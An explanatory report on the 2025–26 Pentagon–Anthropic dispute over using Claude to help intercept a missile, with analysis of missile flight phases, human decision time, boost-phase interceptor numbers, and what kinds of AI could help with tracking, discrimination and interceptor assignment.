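# Using AI to intercept a strategic missile, and the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance

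## What is the missile scenario, and which decisions does it contain?

The missile scenario is a hypothetical case from contract talks between the United States Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. During the winter of 2025–26, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military would be allowed to use Claude to help shoot down a missile flying at the United States.

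Claude is a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text that answers in text and can carry out tasks when given access to other programs. American intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, Pentagon officials asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses", under which a supplier may not bar anything the law allows. The disagreement led to a ban on Anthropic's products and a lawsuit. Michael used the missile scenario to test the limit on autonomous warfare, choosing a case in which a machine might have to act faster than a person can and hardly anyone would want it to hold back.

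### The question and the disputed answer

The news site Semafor made the exchange public on February 24, 2026. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) placed it in early December and reported that Michael asked whether Anthropic, if its models could stop a hypersonic missile attack, would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Days later the Washington Post published a defence official's version, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. In that version, the meeting took place in January and the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a long-range missile that usually carries nuclear warheads.

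Michael then gave his own account at least three times, and the details changed from one to the next. He told it to a group of technology investors on the March 6 All-In podcast, *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), and to the court in a sworn declaration on March 24. He also told it on another podcast, Ruthless, in an interview that CDR Salamander partly transcribed at the end of August in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

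| Account | Date of the exchange | Weapon | Time to act | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | None given | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January | An ICBM | "Minutes and seconds" | Call us and we'd work it out |
| Michael, on All-In | None given | A Chinese hypersonic missile | 90 seconds "before it separates" | An exception for the missile; a call for any other exception |
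| Michael's declaration, in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | December 4, 2025 | None named | None given | Call in real time for an exception |
| Michael on Ruthless, in CDR Salamander | None given | A Chinese hypersonic missile | Two minutes | Call me |

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti it was "patently false" that Amodei had suggested officials seek the company's permission to intercept missiles. The spokesman added that every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses".

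December is the better-supported date. Michael gave the date as December 4 under oath, which fits Semafor's timing, and the Post's article treats the meeting it describes as the one Semafor had already reported. The Post's official may have got the month wrong, or the question may have come up more than once, since Michael describes about three months of talks in which he put several scenarios to the company.

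The answer is harder to establish because Michael's own accounts differ. On All-In, he said Anthropic had agreed to grant an exception for the hypersonic missile, and had given the same reply about a swarm of drones. He objected to negotiating each exception because he could not foresee twenty years of military uses. The telephone call came up later in that interview, after a host mentioned the September 11 attacks, when Michael quoted Amodei as saying "just call me if you need another exception". In the later Ruthless interview, Michael presented the call as the answer to the missile scenario.

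These claims differ on whether a crew could use the software as soon as a missile rose, because the contract already contained the exception, or would have to phone a company while the missile climbed. Michael's March version is fairly close to Anthropic's on this point. Anthropic's position had certainly settled by February 24, when, Albergotti reported, Amodei repeated to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Claude could automate missile defence.

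People also confuse two sets of contract terms. On Ruthless, Michael complained that the agreement he inherited forbade using the company's AI to defend against a missile attack. Anthropic's statement concerns the language it proposed afterwards, so both could be true. The inherited contract would help to test his complaint, but it stayed secret while the two sides argued in public, and The Intercept (2026) sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic's claim about its drafts can also be checked, at least in principle. Michael and Amodei traded contract language by email from December 4 to March 4, and the emails came out in court in mid-2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic*.

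No public record settles what Amodei said in the room. Michael says twenty people heard it, but no recording or minutes have surfaced, and the accounts come from the two sides or from unnamed people close to them. The parts of Michael's sworn statement quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mention a call "in real time" and a "usage exception" but no missile. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict the military's chain of decisions beyond its usage policies. That counts against the idea that the company wanted a standing veto over operations, but Amodei may still have given a loose answer to an awkward hypothetical, which the other side then took literally.

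### One missile, from launch to impact

ICBMs and hypersonic missiles pose different problems for a defender, so it matters which one Michael had in mind. An ICBM launched from a silo in Asia at an American city roughly 10,000 kilometres away would take about half an hour to arrive.

The missile's engines burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. The exhaust is hot enough for American satellites, some of them 36,000 kilometres up, to detect it in infrared soon after the missile clears the clouds. The missile is the best target during this phase because it is one large, bright object still carrying all its warheads and decoys. But nobody can yet predict with confidence where it will land, because its path can change while the engines burn.

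The engine then cuts out at roughly seven kilometres a second, and the missile coasts through space. This midcourse phase lasts about twenty minutes and carries the payload more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, over twice the altitude of the International Space Station. Gravity now determines the path, so computers can predict the point of impact quite well. During this phase, a small carrier stage releases one or more warheads and can also release decoys, such as metal-coated balloons. With no air to slow them, a light balloon and a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms fly side by side at the same speed. Missile engineers use the term "discrimination" for telling the real warhead from the decoys and debris around it.

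The terminal phase begins when these objects fall back into the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up. Air drag strips away the balloons while the heavy warhead keeps falling. This makes the warhead much easier to identify, but the defender has a minute or less to act.

A hypersonic glide vehicle is also launched by a rocket, and to a satellite the launch looks like that of any other large missile. After separation, the vehicle drops back into the upper atmosphere and glides for most of the distance, rather than coasting in a high arc through space. Because it can steer during the glide, the defender cannot calculate the point of impact from its speed and direction at burnout. Ground radars also detect it late, because it flies low and stays below the horizon for longer, and interceptors built to strike in space cannot follow it into the atmosphere.

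The newer weapons called "hypersonic" differ from ordinary ICBM warheads in their long, steerable glide. The name causes some confusion because an ordinary ICBM warhead is also hypersonic, coming down at about twenty times the speed of sound.

Michael's podcast scenario takes place in the boost phase. He spoke of 90 seconds before the missile separates and releases its decoys, and of wanting to "hit it from space". That would mean attacking the rising rocket with a weapon in orbit, of the sort planned for Golden Dome, the layered homeland missile defence programme that the United States began in January 2025. An Associated Press report, published in SecurityWeek as *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, described this as 90 seconds "to respond" to the missile, which sounds like the length of the whole emergency. Michael was describing one window near the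 start of a much longer flight, and whether that window is realistic is a separate question.

Whether the rocket carries a glide vehicle or an ordinary warhead hardly matters to a defender trying to hit it before separation, but it matters a great deal afterwards. The decoys in Michael's account suit the ballistic missile better, because a glider spends most of its journey in air, where light decoys would soon fall behind.

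### Attack, interception, retaliation

Press accounts of the scenario often confuse shooting a missile down with striking back at whoever fired it. The Washington Post described speed as critical to "detection and counterstrike", and the Associated Press called the interception an "autonomous counterattack". But an interceptor that destroys a warhead in space does not attack anyone, and different people decide whether to launch an interceptor and whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The scenario contains three decisions.

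One decision is whether an attack is under way. Satellites and radars supply the evidence, and crews check whether the equipment is working and whether independent sensors agree. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches the air and space approaches to North America, makes the judgment. The commander tells both governments whether the continent is under attack and how confident the command is.

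The decision whether to intercept falls to the commander of U.S. Northern Command, who is responsible for defending the American homeland against long-range missiles and acts under rules that civilian leaders set in advance. The same general also commands NORAD, so one person is responsible for both the warning judgment and the interception decision. Army crews in Colorado and Alaska operate the ground-based interceptors.

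One decision is whether to retaliate. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense and senior officers may advise, and U.S. Strategic Command carries out the order. A senior defense official told the Post that department policy keeps "a human in the loop" for all decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons.

The answers can vary independently. A country may be certain that it is under attack but have nothing that can reach the missile. It may intercept the missile and choose not to retaliate. It may also fire an interceptor before it is sure what the object is, because wasting an interceptor is far less serious than losing a city. That reasoning doesn't extend to retaliation, because a mistake there could start the war that the warning system exists to detect. When Michael called an automated shot in space "pretty low risk", he was speaking only of interception,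 and even then the claim depends on what the interceptor might hit if the warning is wrong.

When time is short, the hardest decisions to keep separate are judging whether a launch is an attack and intercepting the missile. Officers have a predicted point of impact before they fire in the midcourse phase, but not in the boost phase, and a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead during its first minutes. Anyone who wants to destroy missiles before their warheads separate must therefore either fire on less evidence than present midcourse defences need or decide beforehand which launches count as attacks.

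Michael asked Amodei about interception, but AI could in principle help with all three decisions by sorting sensor data for the warning officers, ranking targets for the interceptors, or drafting options for the president. An exception for "missile defence" that did not say which of these tasks it covered would leave much open to interpretation. Warning is the awkward case because the same estimate of what is in the air goes to both the crew that fires the interceptors and the president, who decides whether to respond.

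### In the loop and on the loop

People who debate automated weapons describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. One example is an armed drone whose crew watches a video feed, picks a target and fires the missile, though the drone may fly much of its route on autopilot.

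With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Pentagon policy calls such a weapon operator-supervised. The Phalanx gun on American warships can work this way. In automatic mode, it finds an incoming missile by radar and fires without waiting for a sailor's approval, which would often come too late.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition, fits this definition because it circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source without anyone approving the particular radar it hits. The definition also includes operator-supervised weapons, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system even when a sailor is ready to intervene, although some people reserve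 the word "autonomous" for machines that nobody is watching.

Michael said on All-In that a human "doesn't have the reaction time" and might not be able to pick out the target by eye. If so, no one could approve each shot. Such an interceptor would count as an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, even if an officer supervised it. Anthropic had a usage policy against lethal autonomous warfare, which is why people there had to discuss an exception.

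The Ruthless version makes this less clear because Michael added, according to the transcript in CDR Salamander, that "there's a guy with a joystick who could do this." He may have been speaking ironically, or the transcript may have lost a word. Taken literally, the remark puts a person in control of the weapon. A weapon that a person aims and fires is not autonomous, so the missile would then have been a poor test of Anthropic's limit.

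### Software with more than one use

"Dual-use" ordinarily describes goods with both civilian and military uses. In the missile scenario, the term is more useful if it describes software that serves both interception and other military or surveillance tasks.

Michael gave an example on All-In without using the term. He said that AI trained in automatic target recognition could tell a drone from the decoys it throws out, then asked whether it could also "identify a person", so that a weapon would go after the right one. He presented this as a gain in safety, and it may be one. It also shows how short the step is from targeting an unmanned machine to targeting a human being, since in both cases the software takes in sensor readings, sorts what it finds and marks something as the target.

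Surveillance and missile warning both involve combining scattered data. Amodei argued, in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported, that powerful AI can combine location records, browsing history and social associations into a picture of any American's life, though each piece looks harmless alone. A missile-warning centre combines satellite and radar data into a track of a single object.

This likeness is less of a worry for a program that has only learned to sort warheads from balloons by their radar echoes, since it cannot read anyone's browsing history and a buyer could easily confine it to missile defence. The worry is stronger for a general-purpose model such as Claude, which can take on a new task from a new written instruction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot view the military's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing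 its usage policy, which is "a purely contractual limit". If Anthropic allowed Claude into missile defence, the wording of the contract would be its only means of limiting what else the military did with the model.

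## How much time would a person have to decide?

A person would have roughly ten minutes or more to approve a shot at an ICBM's warhead while it coasts through space. They would have between zero and about half a minute to approve a shot from orbit at the same missile while its engines burn. Michael based his case for automation on the shot from orbit.

In each case, the time to decide runs from when sensors have detected and tracked the missile until the last moment an interceptor can launch and still hit it soon enough to protect the target. The missile's total flight time is a poor guide to this, because even a long flight can leave very little time to decide.

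### An ICBM coasting through space

A missile takes about 35 minutes to fly 10,000 km, according to Wright's MIT analysis, *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). The United States would try to hit the warhead in midcourse with 44 ground-based interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. In the sequence described in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), satellites and forward radars report the launch within a minute. Once the engines have stopped, larger radars track the warhead and nearby objects, and crews then fire interceptors that reach about 7.2 km/s.

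Suppose that the radars have a good track ten minutes after the missile's launch, and that the interceptor takes about ten minutes to travel the 4,000 km to its target. It must hit the warhead before re-entry, at around minute 34, so the crew has to fire by minute 24, which is 14 minutes after getting a good track. These figures are illustrative and not the Army's, but an officer would still have time to approve firing if each were wrong by a minute or two.

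The crew would also have to decide in those minutes what to fire at and when. The American Physical Society expects it to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead, so 44 interceptors would be enough for about ten objects, and one missile can release more decoys than that. Waiting longer gives the sensors more chance to tell the objects apart. But a crew that wanted to see whether its first shot had worked before firing again would have to take that first shot early, which would use up most of the 14 minutes. No test of the system has included a second shot fired after checking the result of the first.

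### Missiles from submarines, and gliders

The budgets for the other two missiles are rougher, and the figures here come from basic ballistics and geometry.

A submarine can shorten the flight by firing from close to the coast. A missile fired on an ordinary arc from 2,000 km out in the Atlantic would land about twelve minutes after launch, and sooner on a flatter path. Interceptors would need about twelve minutes to reach Washington from Alaska, and about nine from California. Once the sensors have taken two or three minutes to detect and track the missile, no time is left to decide. A machine that instantly approved launching the interceptors would hardly help, because they start too far away. A battery near the target could still fire in the last minute, so its crew could use most of the flight to get permission.

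A glide vehicle from Asia would take about as long to arrive as an ICBM. At an average of 5 km/s, it would cover 10,000 km in 33 minutes. Commanders would know for most of that time that something was coming, but ground radars would detect it late. They can detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km from more than 3,000 km away, but a glider at an altitude of 50 km from only about 800 km. At 4 km/s, the glider would cover those 800 km in a little over three minutes. If tracking takes one minute and the interceptor's flight another, a person has about a minute to decide. Satellites that could follow the glider all the way would give that person considerably more time, if the defender also had an interceptor that could catch it.

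### A missile with its engines burning

An interceptor in orbit has to hit the missile before its engines stop, because the interceptor steers by their plume. This deadline depends on how long the engines burn, not on how far the missile flies, so the interceptor has about the same time to hit a missile launched from a silo, a missile launched from a submarine or a booster carrying a glider if their engines burn equally long.

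Part of the missile's burn is over before a defender can fire an interceptor. A solid-fuel ICBM takes about 30 seconds to climb to seven kilometres, where satellites can reliably detect it above the clouds. Computers then need about 15 seconds of tracking to work out roughly where to aim. The American Physical Society's panel therefore puts the earliest shot at 45 seconds after launch, or 65 seconds for a liquid-fuel missile, which climbs more slowly. The panel calls any further delay decision time, which includes checking whether the object is an ICBM, another kind of rocket or a trick, and whether the defence's own equipment is working.

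A simple example, for illustration only, shows what such a delay costs. A missile burns for 180 seconds, the defence confirms its track at 60 seconds, and the interceptor averages 4 km/s. The sum is:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − time of confirmed track − time spent deciding)

If no one deliberates, the interceptor has 120 seconds and can reach a missile 480 km away. Deliberating for 20 seconds cuts its time to 100 seconds and its reach to 400 km.

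The lost 80 km matters because satellites in low orbit never stay over one place, so the defender needs enough of them to have one within reach of the launch site at every moment. Each interceptor covers a circular area that grows with the square of its reach, so the number needed is inversely proportional to that square. Cutting the reach from 480 km to 400 km multiplies the number by (480/400)², or 1.44. Taking 20 seconds to decide therefore requires 44 per cent more interceptors, taking 30 seconds requires 78 per cent more, and taking a full minute requires four times as many.

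The American Physical Society made the same comparison in more detail, using models of two North Korean missiles. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for about 170.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
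| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |

For the slower missile, the simple formula comes close to the panel's result. The interceptor has 220 seconds to fly with no decision time and 190 seconds with it, which implies an increase of 34 per cent. For the faster missile, the formula gives an increase of 78 per cent, while the panel found 125 per cent. More than half of that difference arises because the panel's interceptor takes about 40 seconds to accelerate to 4 km/s. This shortens its reach by about 80 km, which is a larger share of the total when the flight is short. The simple formula therefore understates the effect of decision time.

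Most of the panel's other assumptions favour the defender. It assumes that interceptors never fail, that only one is fired at each missile, and that the attacker uses no countermeasures. The fleets in the table also leave Alaska and the northern cities of the mainland undefended. To protect Boston from a Hwasong-18, an interceptor would have to hit the missile within 145 seconds of launch, not the 165 seconds used for the table.

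The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops these systems, rejected the first edition of the study in 2022. According to Breaking Defense (2022), the agency disputed the finding that no American system had proved effective against realistic ICBM threats, and cited its recent successful tests. The dispute did not concern how many seconds are available in the boost phase.

Later estimates support the same conclusion. *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), an abstract for a physics conference, estimates that stopping one solid-fuel ICBM would take 4,000 interceptors and stopping ten would take 40,000, if 30 seconds are allowed for assessment. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Stein, Lewis and Lair modelled firing interceptors 15, 30 and 45 seconds after the missile's launch. They found that the choice of firing time could roughly double the number of interceptors needed against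 a hypothetical missile that burns for only 100 seconds.

A designer could compensate for the delay by making the satellites heavier instead of adding more, because a bigger rocket makes the interceptor faster. Wright calculated the weights for a fleet of 2,000 satellites, evenly spaced along their orbits and facing a missile that burns for three minutes. Each satellite would weigh 855 kg with no decision time and 2,490 kg with 30 seconds to decide.

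The time a person would have to decide therefore depends partly on how much the Pentagon spends. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fleet of 7,800 satellites able to stop ten ICBMs would cost $720 billion over two decades, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Stein and colleagues infer from their own model that a recent report by the office assumed firing about 15 seconds after launch. If they mean the same estimate, even $720 billion would leave no time for anyone to decide. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would not build the orbital layer if it proved unaffordable.

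### Why a faster decision may not help

An AI that decided in a fraction of a second would remove the human delay, but much of the wait would remain, because the missile first has to travel some distance.

Wright notes that a solid-fuel missile travels less than 10 km between the 30th and 45th seconds of its flight. That gives the defender very little evidence of the missile's type or destination. By 75 seconds it has covered about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, which confirms the kind of fuel and narrows down the path. An interceptor launched before then has only a rough aim point and must carry extra fuel to correct its course. It may also be used on a harmless rocket when very few other interceptors are in position. Wright therefore doubts the value of the very early shots that the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton has promised from AI tracking.

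The American Physical Society is a little more open to the idea that better sensors and machine learning might speed up both the tracking and the decision to fire, though nobody has yet measured by how much. Both views could be right. Software may well extract more information from each second of data, but at 45 seconds a rocket that later turns towards Alaska can look exactly like one that doesn't.

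Sensors would spend most of a 30-second allowance gathering evidence. The officer would get a classification near the end and have a few seconds to accept or reject it. An automated system would have to wait almost as long to reach the same confidence.

### Testing Michael's 90 seconds

Michael told Pirate Wires, an online publication, that it was impractical to put people in space to find, target and shoot a missile in the 90 seconds available. Nobody would need to be in space, since a radio signal from the ground takes a fraction of a second to arrive. The 90-second figure is still worth checking, and it could refer to several things.

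Wright reports that analysts believe the boost phase of China's solid-fuel ICBMs, which could reach the United States, lasts about three minutes. Stein and colleagues use 190 seconds for the type they expect in China's new silos. Engineers could build missiles that burn out faster. Pentagon studies from the 1980s concluded that a long-range missile could burn out in under a minute. A defender would have almost no time to shoot at such a missile, whether or not a person made the decision.

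The 90-second figure fits much better as the interceptor's flight time. In the American Physical Society model of a solid-fuel missile, the interceptor must hit by 165 seconds to be useful. If the defence fires at 45 seconds, the interceptor has 120 seconds to fly, which matches the two minutes Michael gave in his later podcast interview. If the defence waits another 30 seconds, the interceptor has 90. On that reading, a person would already have had 30 seconds to decide before the 90 seconds began. Michael has not explained how he arrived at either number, so the match may be a coincidence.

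A person could not spend the 90 seconds deciding whether to fire. If an officer took 90 seconds to decide after the first firing solution, the interceptor would have 30 seconds to fly and, at the acceleration the panel assumes, would travel about 44 km.

Michael's figure is therefore plausible for a solid-fuel missile in its boost phase and an interceptor already in orbit. It is wrong for a liquid-fuel missile like the Hwasong-15, which leaves the interceptor more than three minutes even after a 30-second decision, and it does not apply to the ground-based interceptors that the United States has today. Michael is right that requiring a person to approve each shot would seriously weaken an orbital interceptor, but that weapon does not exist yet. In late November 2025, the Space Force gave 18 companies contracts to design boost-phase interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's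 *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, so the design work had barely started when Michael put the question to Amodei in December.

### Deciding before the attack

If nobody has time to decide during the boost phase, people can decide earlier. Commanders and civilian leaders could write rules of engagement specifying which launches the system may attack, based on the launch site, the appearance of the rocket's plume, the number of rockets launched together and how tense relations are at the time. The software would apply these rules when a launch occurred.

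Officials could leave this authority in force permanently or switch it on only in a crisis. Waiting for a crisis gives them hours or days to consider the step, and keeps the weapon from firing at a stray rocket at other times. It also leaves the country without a boost-phase defence against a surprise attack, which is the case Michael described.

Industry already favours a smaller role for people during the engagement. Wald, speaking for Booz Allen Hamilton to Defense One (2025), proposed moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, with software recommending the intercepts and two people doing the work of a dozen. Booz Allen wants to sell such a system, so its support is unsurprising.

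This kind of supervision could be more than a formality if the officer can call off an interceptor after launch. The interceptor would fly for 90 seconds or more, several times as long as anyone would have had before firing, and the evidence about the missile would improve throughout. It would need a dependable radio link and a way to miss on purpose. A cancelled shot would still waste an interceptor and could leave a gap in coverage, though in the American Physical Society model the satellites' movement fills the gap in about 200 seconds. An attacker who knew this could try to provoke a wasted shot and launch the real missile immediately afterwards.

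The rules would be hard to write well, mainly because they have to rely on what the sensors can measure at 45 seconds. A missile's heading is still uncertain then, so the rules could not simply limit fire to missiles heading for the United States. They would have to use a cruder criterion, such as any large rocket from a certain area. Stein and colleagues warn that a system firing at 15 seconds could attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments on short flights. Governments could exempt launches that other countries announce beforehand, which would protect most satellites but also show an attacker how to disguise a missile.

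An opponent would also study the rules, or infer them by watching the system. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets with boosters that resemble the first stage of one of its ICBMs, so that the defence uses up its interceptors on them. A person might notice the pattern after the second or third launch, but software under fixed instructions would keep firing until someone changed them. Whoever did so would have to accept the risk that the next rocket was an ICBM.

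A boost-phase hit usually stops the rocket without destroying the warhead, which flies on and falls short. For a missile from North Korea, the American Physical Society lists China, Russia, Canada and parts of the United States short of the target as places where the warhead could land and explode. The exact place depends on the second at which the interceptor strikes, so the people writing the rules could not know it beforehand. They would have to agree in advance to save an American city by letting a nuclear warhead fall somewhere else, possibly on a country that had no part in the attack.

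## What would AI do in an interception, and is a language model suited to it?

During an attack, AI would mainly help find the warhead among the objects flying with it and choose which interceptors to fire at which missiles. Specialised programs are much better at both jobs than a language model such as Claude. Claude could be more useful before an attack, helping people write the software, plan the defence and read intelligence. During an attack, it might advise a crew that had several minutes to spare.

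In missile defence, "AI" can mean conventional software, a trained classifier or a language model. Conventional software follows equations and rules that engineers wrote. A trained classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, such as thousands of radar echoes marked "warhead" or "balloon", and estimates which label fits a new echo. A language model such as Claude works mainly with text. Officials often don't say which kind they mean. In August 2025 the Pentagon showed companies slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" (fire control means aiming and launching weapons). According to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), officials did not explain what the concept would mean in practice.

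### From a flash of heat to a track

Warning satellites take infrared images of the Earth in quick succession. Software subtracts the steady background and looks for a bright spot that moves and changes as a climbing rocket's plume would. Sunlit clouds and fires can also produce bright spots, so engineers set a detection threshold. A lower threshold catches a launch sooner but raises more false alarms. Most of this is conventional signal processing, though a classifier can help reject false alarms, and Defense One reports that target warning already uses some AI. A language model would not help, because the input is pixel values and the output is a place and a time.

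The next job is to combine what several satellites and radars have seen into one track, a running estimate of where an object is and how fast it is moving. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, a piece of conventional mathematics from 1960. It predicts from the laws of motion where the object should be at the next measurement, then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

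The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more accurate the measurement is relative to the prediction. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 500 km with a typical error of 2 km, and a radar measures 503 km with a typical error of 1 km. The gain is 2² / (2² + 1²), or 0.8, so the new estimate is 502.4 km. Its typical error is about 0.9 km, smaller than the error of either the prediction or the measurement.

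The software also has to work out which measurement belongs to which object. If it gets this wrong, one missile can appear as two, or two as one. Conventional programs keep several possible pairings in memory and drop those that later measurements contradict. One participant at the industry day told Defense One that the armed services still have to coordinate manually, under extreme time pressure, to point their radars at a new threat. The Army general in charge of a task force preparing Golden Dome for use wants crews to be able to use "any sensor, best shooter", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

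In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI to help at this stage. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) described a tool that would combine radar data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert. The intelligence reports are text, so a language model could plausibly read them. The tool would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, about as much as one high-definition video stream. That suggests it would receive data that other computers had already processed rather than raw radar signals.

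The unit will accept a delay of up to five seconds between data arriving and a result appearing, but would prefer two. Even for an interceptor in orbit, a delay this short has a modest effect. In the earlier example, where the interceptor had 120 seconds to fly, a five-second delay would require about 9 per cent more interceptors and a two-second delay about 3 per cent more.

### Telling the warhead from the decoys

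A radar can measure how large an object looks and how it spins or wobbles, and an infrared sensor can measure its temperature. A thin balloon, for example, warms and cools faster than a heavy warhead. The conventional method compares these measurements with engineers' models of each kind of object and calculates which fits best. A trained classifier can do the same job by finding patterns that the engineers did not specify.

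Better software could make the most difference here, but this is also where the training data are worst. No one has fired an ICBM at the United States, and its adversaries do not share their decoys. Engineers have to train a classifier on simulations, their own test targets and whatever American sensors have recorded of foreign test flights. The classifier learns to recognize the decoys those engineers expect, and an attacker can build different ones.

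The attacker could also put the warhead inside a balloon and release twenty empty balloons beside it. If the attacker matched their temperature and motion well enough, the measurements would not contain the information needed to find the warhead, so no classifier could identify it. Insulation and discarded parts of the booster also travel with the warhead, as the American Physical Society points out, and cause some confusion even if the attacker does nothing deliberate. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, told senators in April that adversaries were adding decoys and other aids to get past defences. The Defense Innovation Unit acknowledges in its request that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

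Slower and more familiar objects can be confusing too. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that the attack drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and that no one fired an interceptor.

A language model is a poor choice for this work. An engineer could type the measurements into a prompt, but a model trained on public text would have no special knowledge of how a Chinese decoy cools in space. The few records that might help are mostly classified.

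### Choosing which interceptors to fire

When several missiles arrive at once, someone or something has to divide the interceptors among them. Operations researchers have studied this as the weapon–target assignment problem since the 1950s. In its standard form, the task is to choose the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the damage expected if missile j gets through. The chance that interceptor i destroys missile j is pᵢⱼ, so the chance that it fails is 1 − pᵢⱼ. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it doesn't. When xᵢⱼ is 0, the whole factor equals 1, so interceptors sent elsewhere don't change the product for missile j. Πᵢ multiplies the factors together to give the chance that every interceptor sent at missile j fails, and Σⱼ adds up the expected damage from all the missiles. Each interceptor can go to only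 one missile.

Suppose one missile is heading for a city and another for a military base. Officials have given the city a value of 100 and the base a value of 20. The defence has four interceptors, each with a 56 per cent chance of hitting either missile. A simple program can assign them one at a time, sending each where it reduces the expected damage most.

The first interceptor goes to the city and cuts the expected damage there from 100 to 44. The second also goes to the city and cuts it to 19.4. A third would prevent 10.8 of damage at the city but 11.2 at the base, so it goes to the base. The fourth prevents more damage at the city, so it goes there. With three interceptors at the city and one at the base, the total expected damage is 17.3. An even split would leave 23.2, and sending all four to the city would leave 23.7.

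This example has only 16 possible assignments. With ten missiles and the existing 44 ground-based interceptors, there are 10⁴⁴ if every interceptor is used. No computer can check them all, and mathematicians know of no method that always finds the best answer quickly when every pairing has different odds. Conventional optimisation programs can still find very good answers quickly, and they can be designed to give the same answer each time. Researchers have also tried training neural networks to produce assignments, and these may help when the situation changes from second to second.

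Few satellites are within reach of a rising missile at any moment, so most of the pᵢⱼ are zero and the rest keep changing. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. That seems right for hundreds of simultaneous launches, since a crew that could judge one missile could not compare hundreds of pairings in time.

People still make the most important choice in the formula, which is how much each defended place is worth. No measurement can show that a base is worth a fifth of a city, so officials have to set these values beforehand. If they don't, the programmer's defaults will determine which place gets the extra interceptor.

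### Hitting the target and checking the result

A ground-based interceptor carries a kill vehicle, which separates from its rocket in space and destroys the warhead by colliding with it. The two can approach each other at more than 10 km a second. Conventional control software steers the kill vehicle using a principle sailors know: if another vessel stays in the same direction while getting closer, the two will collide. Many times a second, the software measures how fast the direction to the target is changing and fires small thrusters to stop the change.

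During the last part of the flight, the kill vehicle also has to use its own infrared sensor to tell the warhead from nearby objects, and a small onboard classifier could help. A language model that took one second to answer would be useless for steering, because the kill vehicle would be up to 10 km closer to its target by then.

After an interception attempt, radars and infrared sensors check for a flash, a cloud of fragments and the disappearance of the original track. Conventional software can compare these signs with those expected from a hit, and a classifier could learn to recognise them from tests and simulations. The fragments make this harder because each is another object to sort. Missing a real kill wastes interceptors on a destroyed warhead, while reporting a false one leads the crew to stop firing at a warhead that is still on its way, so a sensible designer would require strong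 evidence before the system reported a kill.

### How much do extra shots help?

The 56 per cent in the example comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018), which lists 10 successful intercepts in 18 attempts by ground-based interceptors since 1999.

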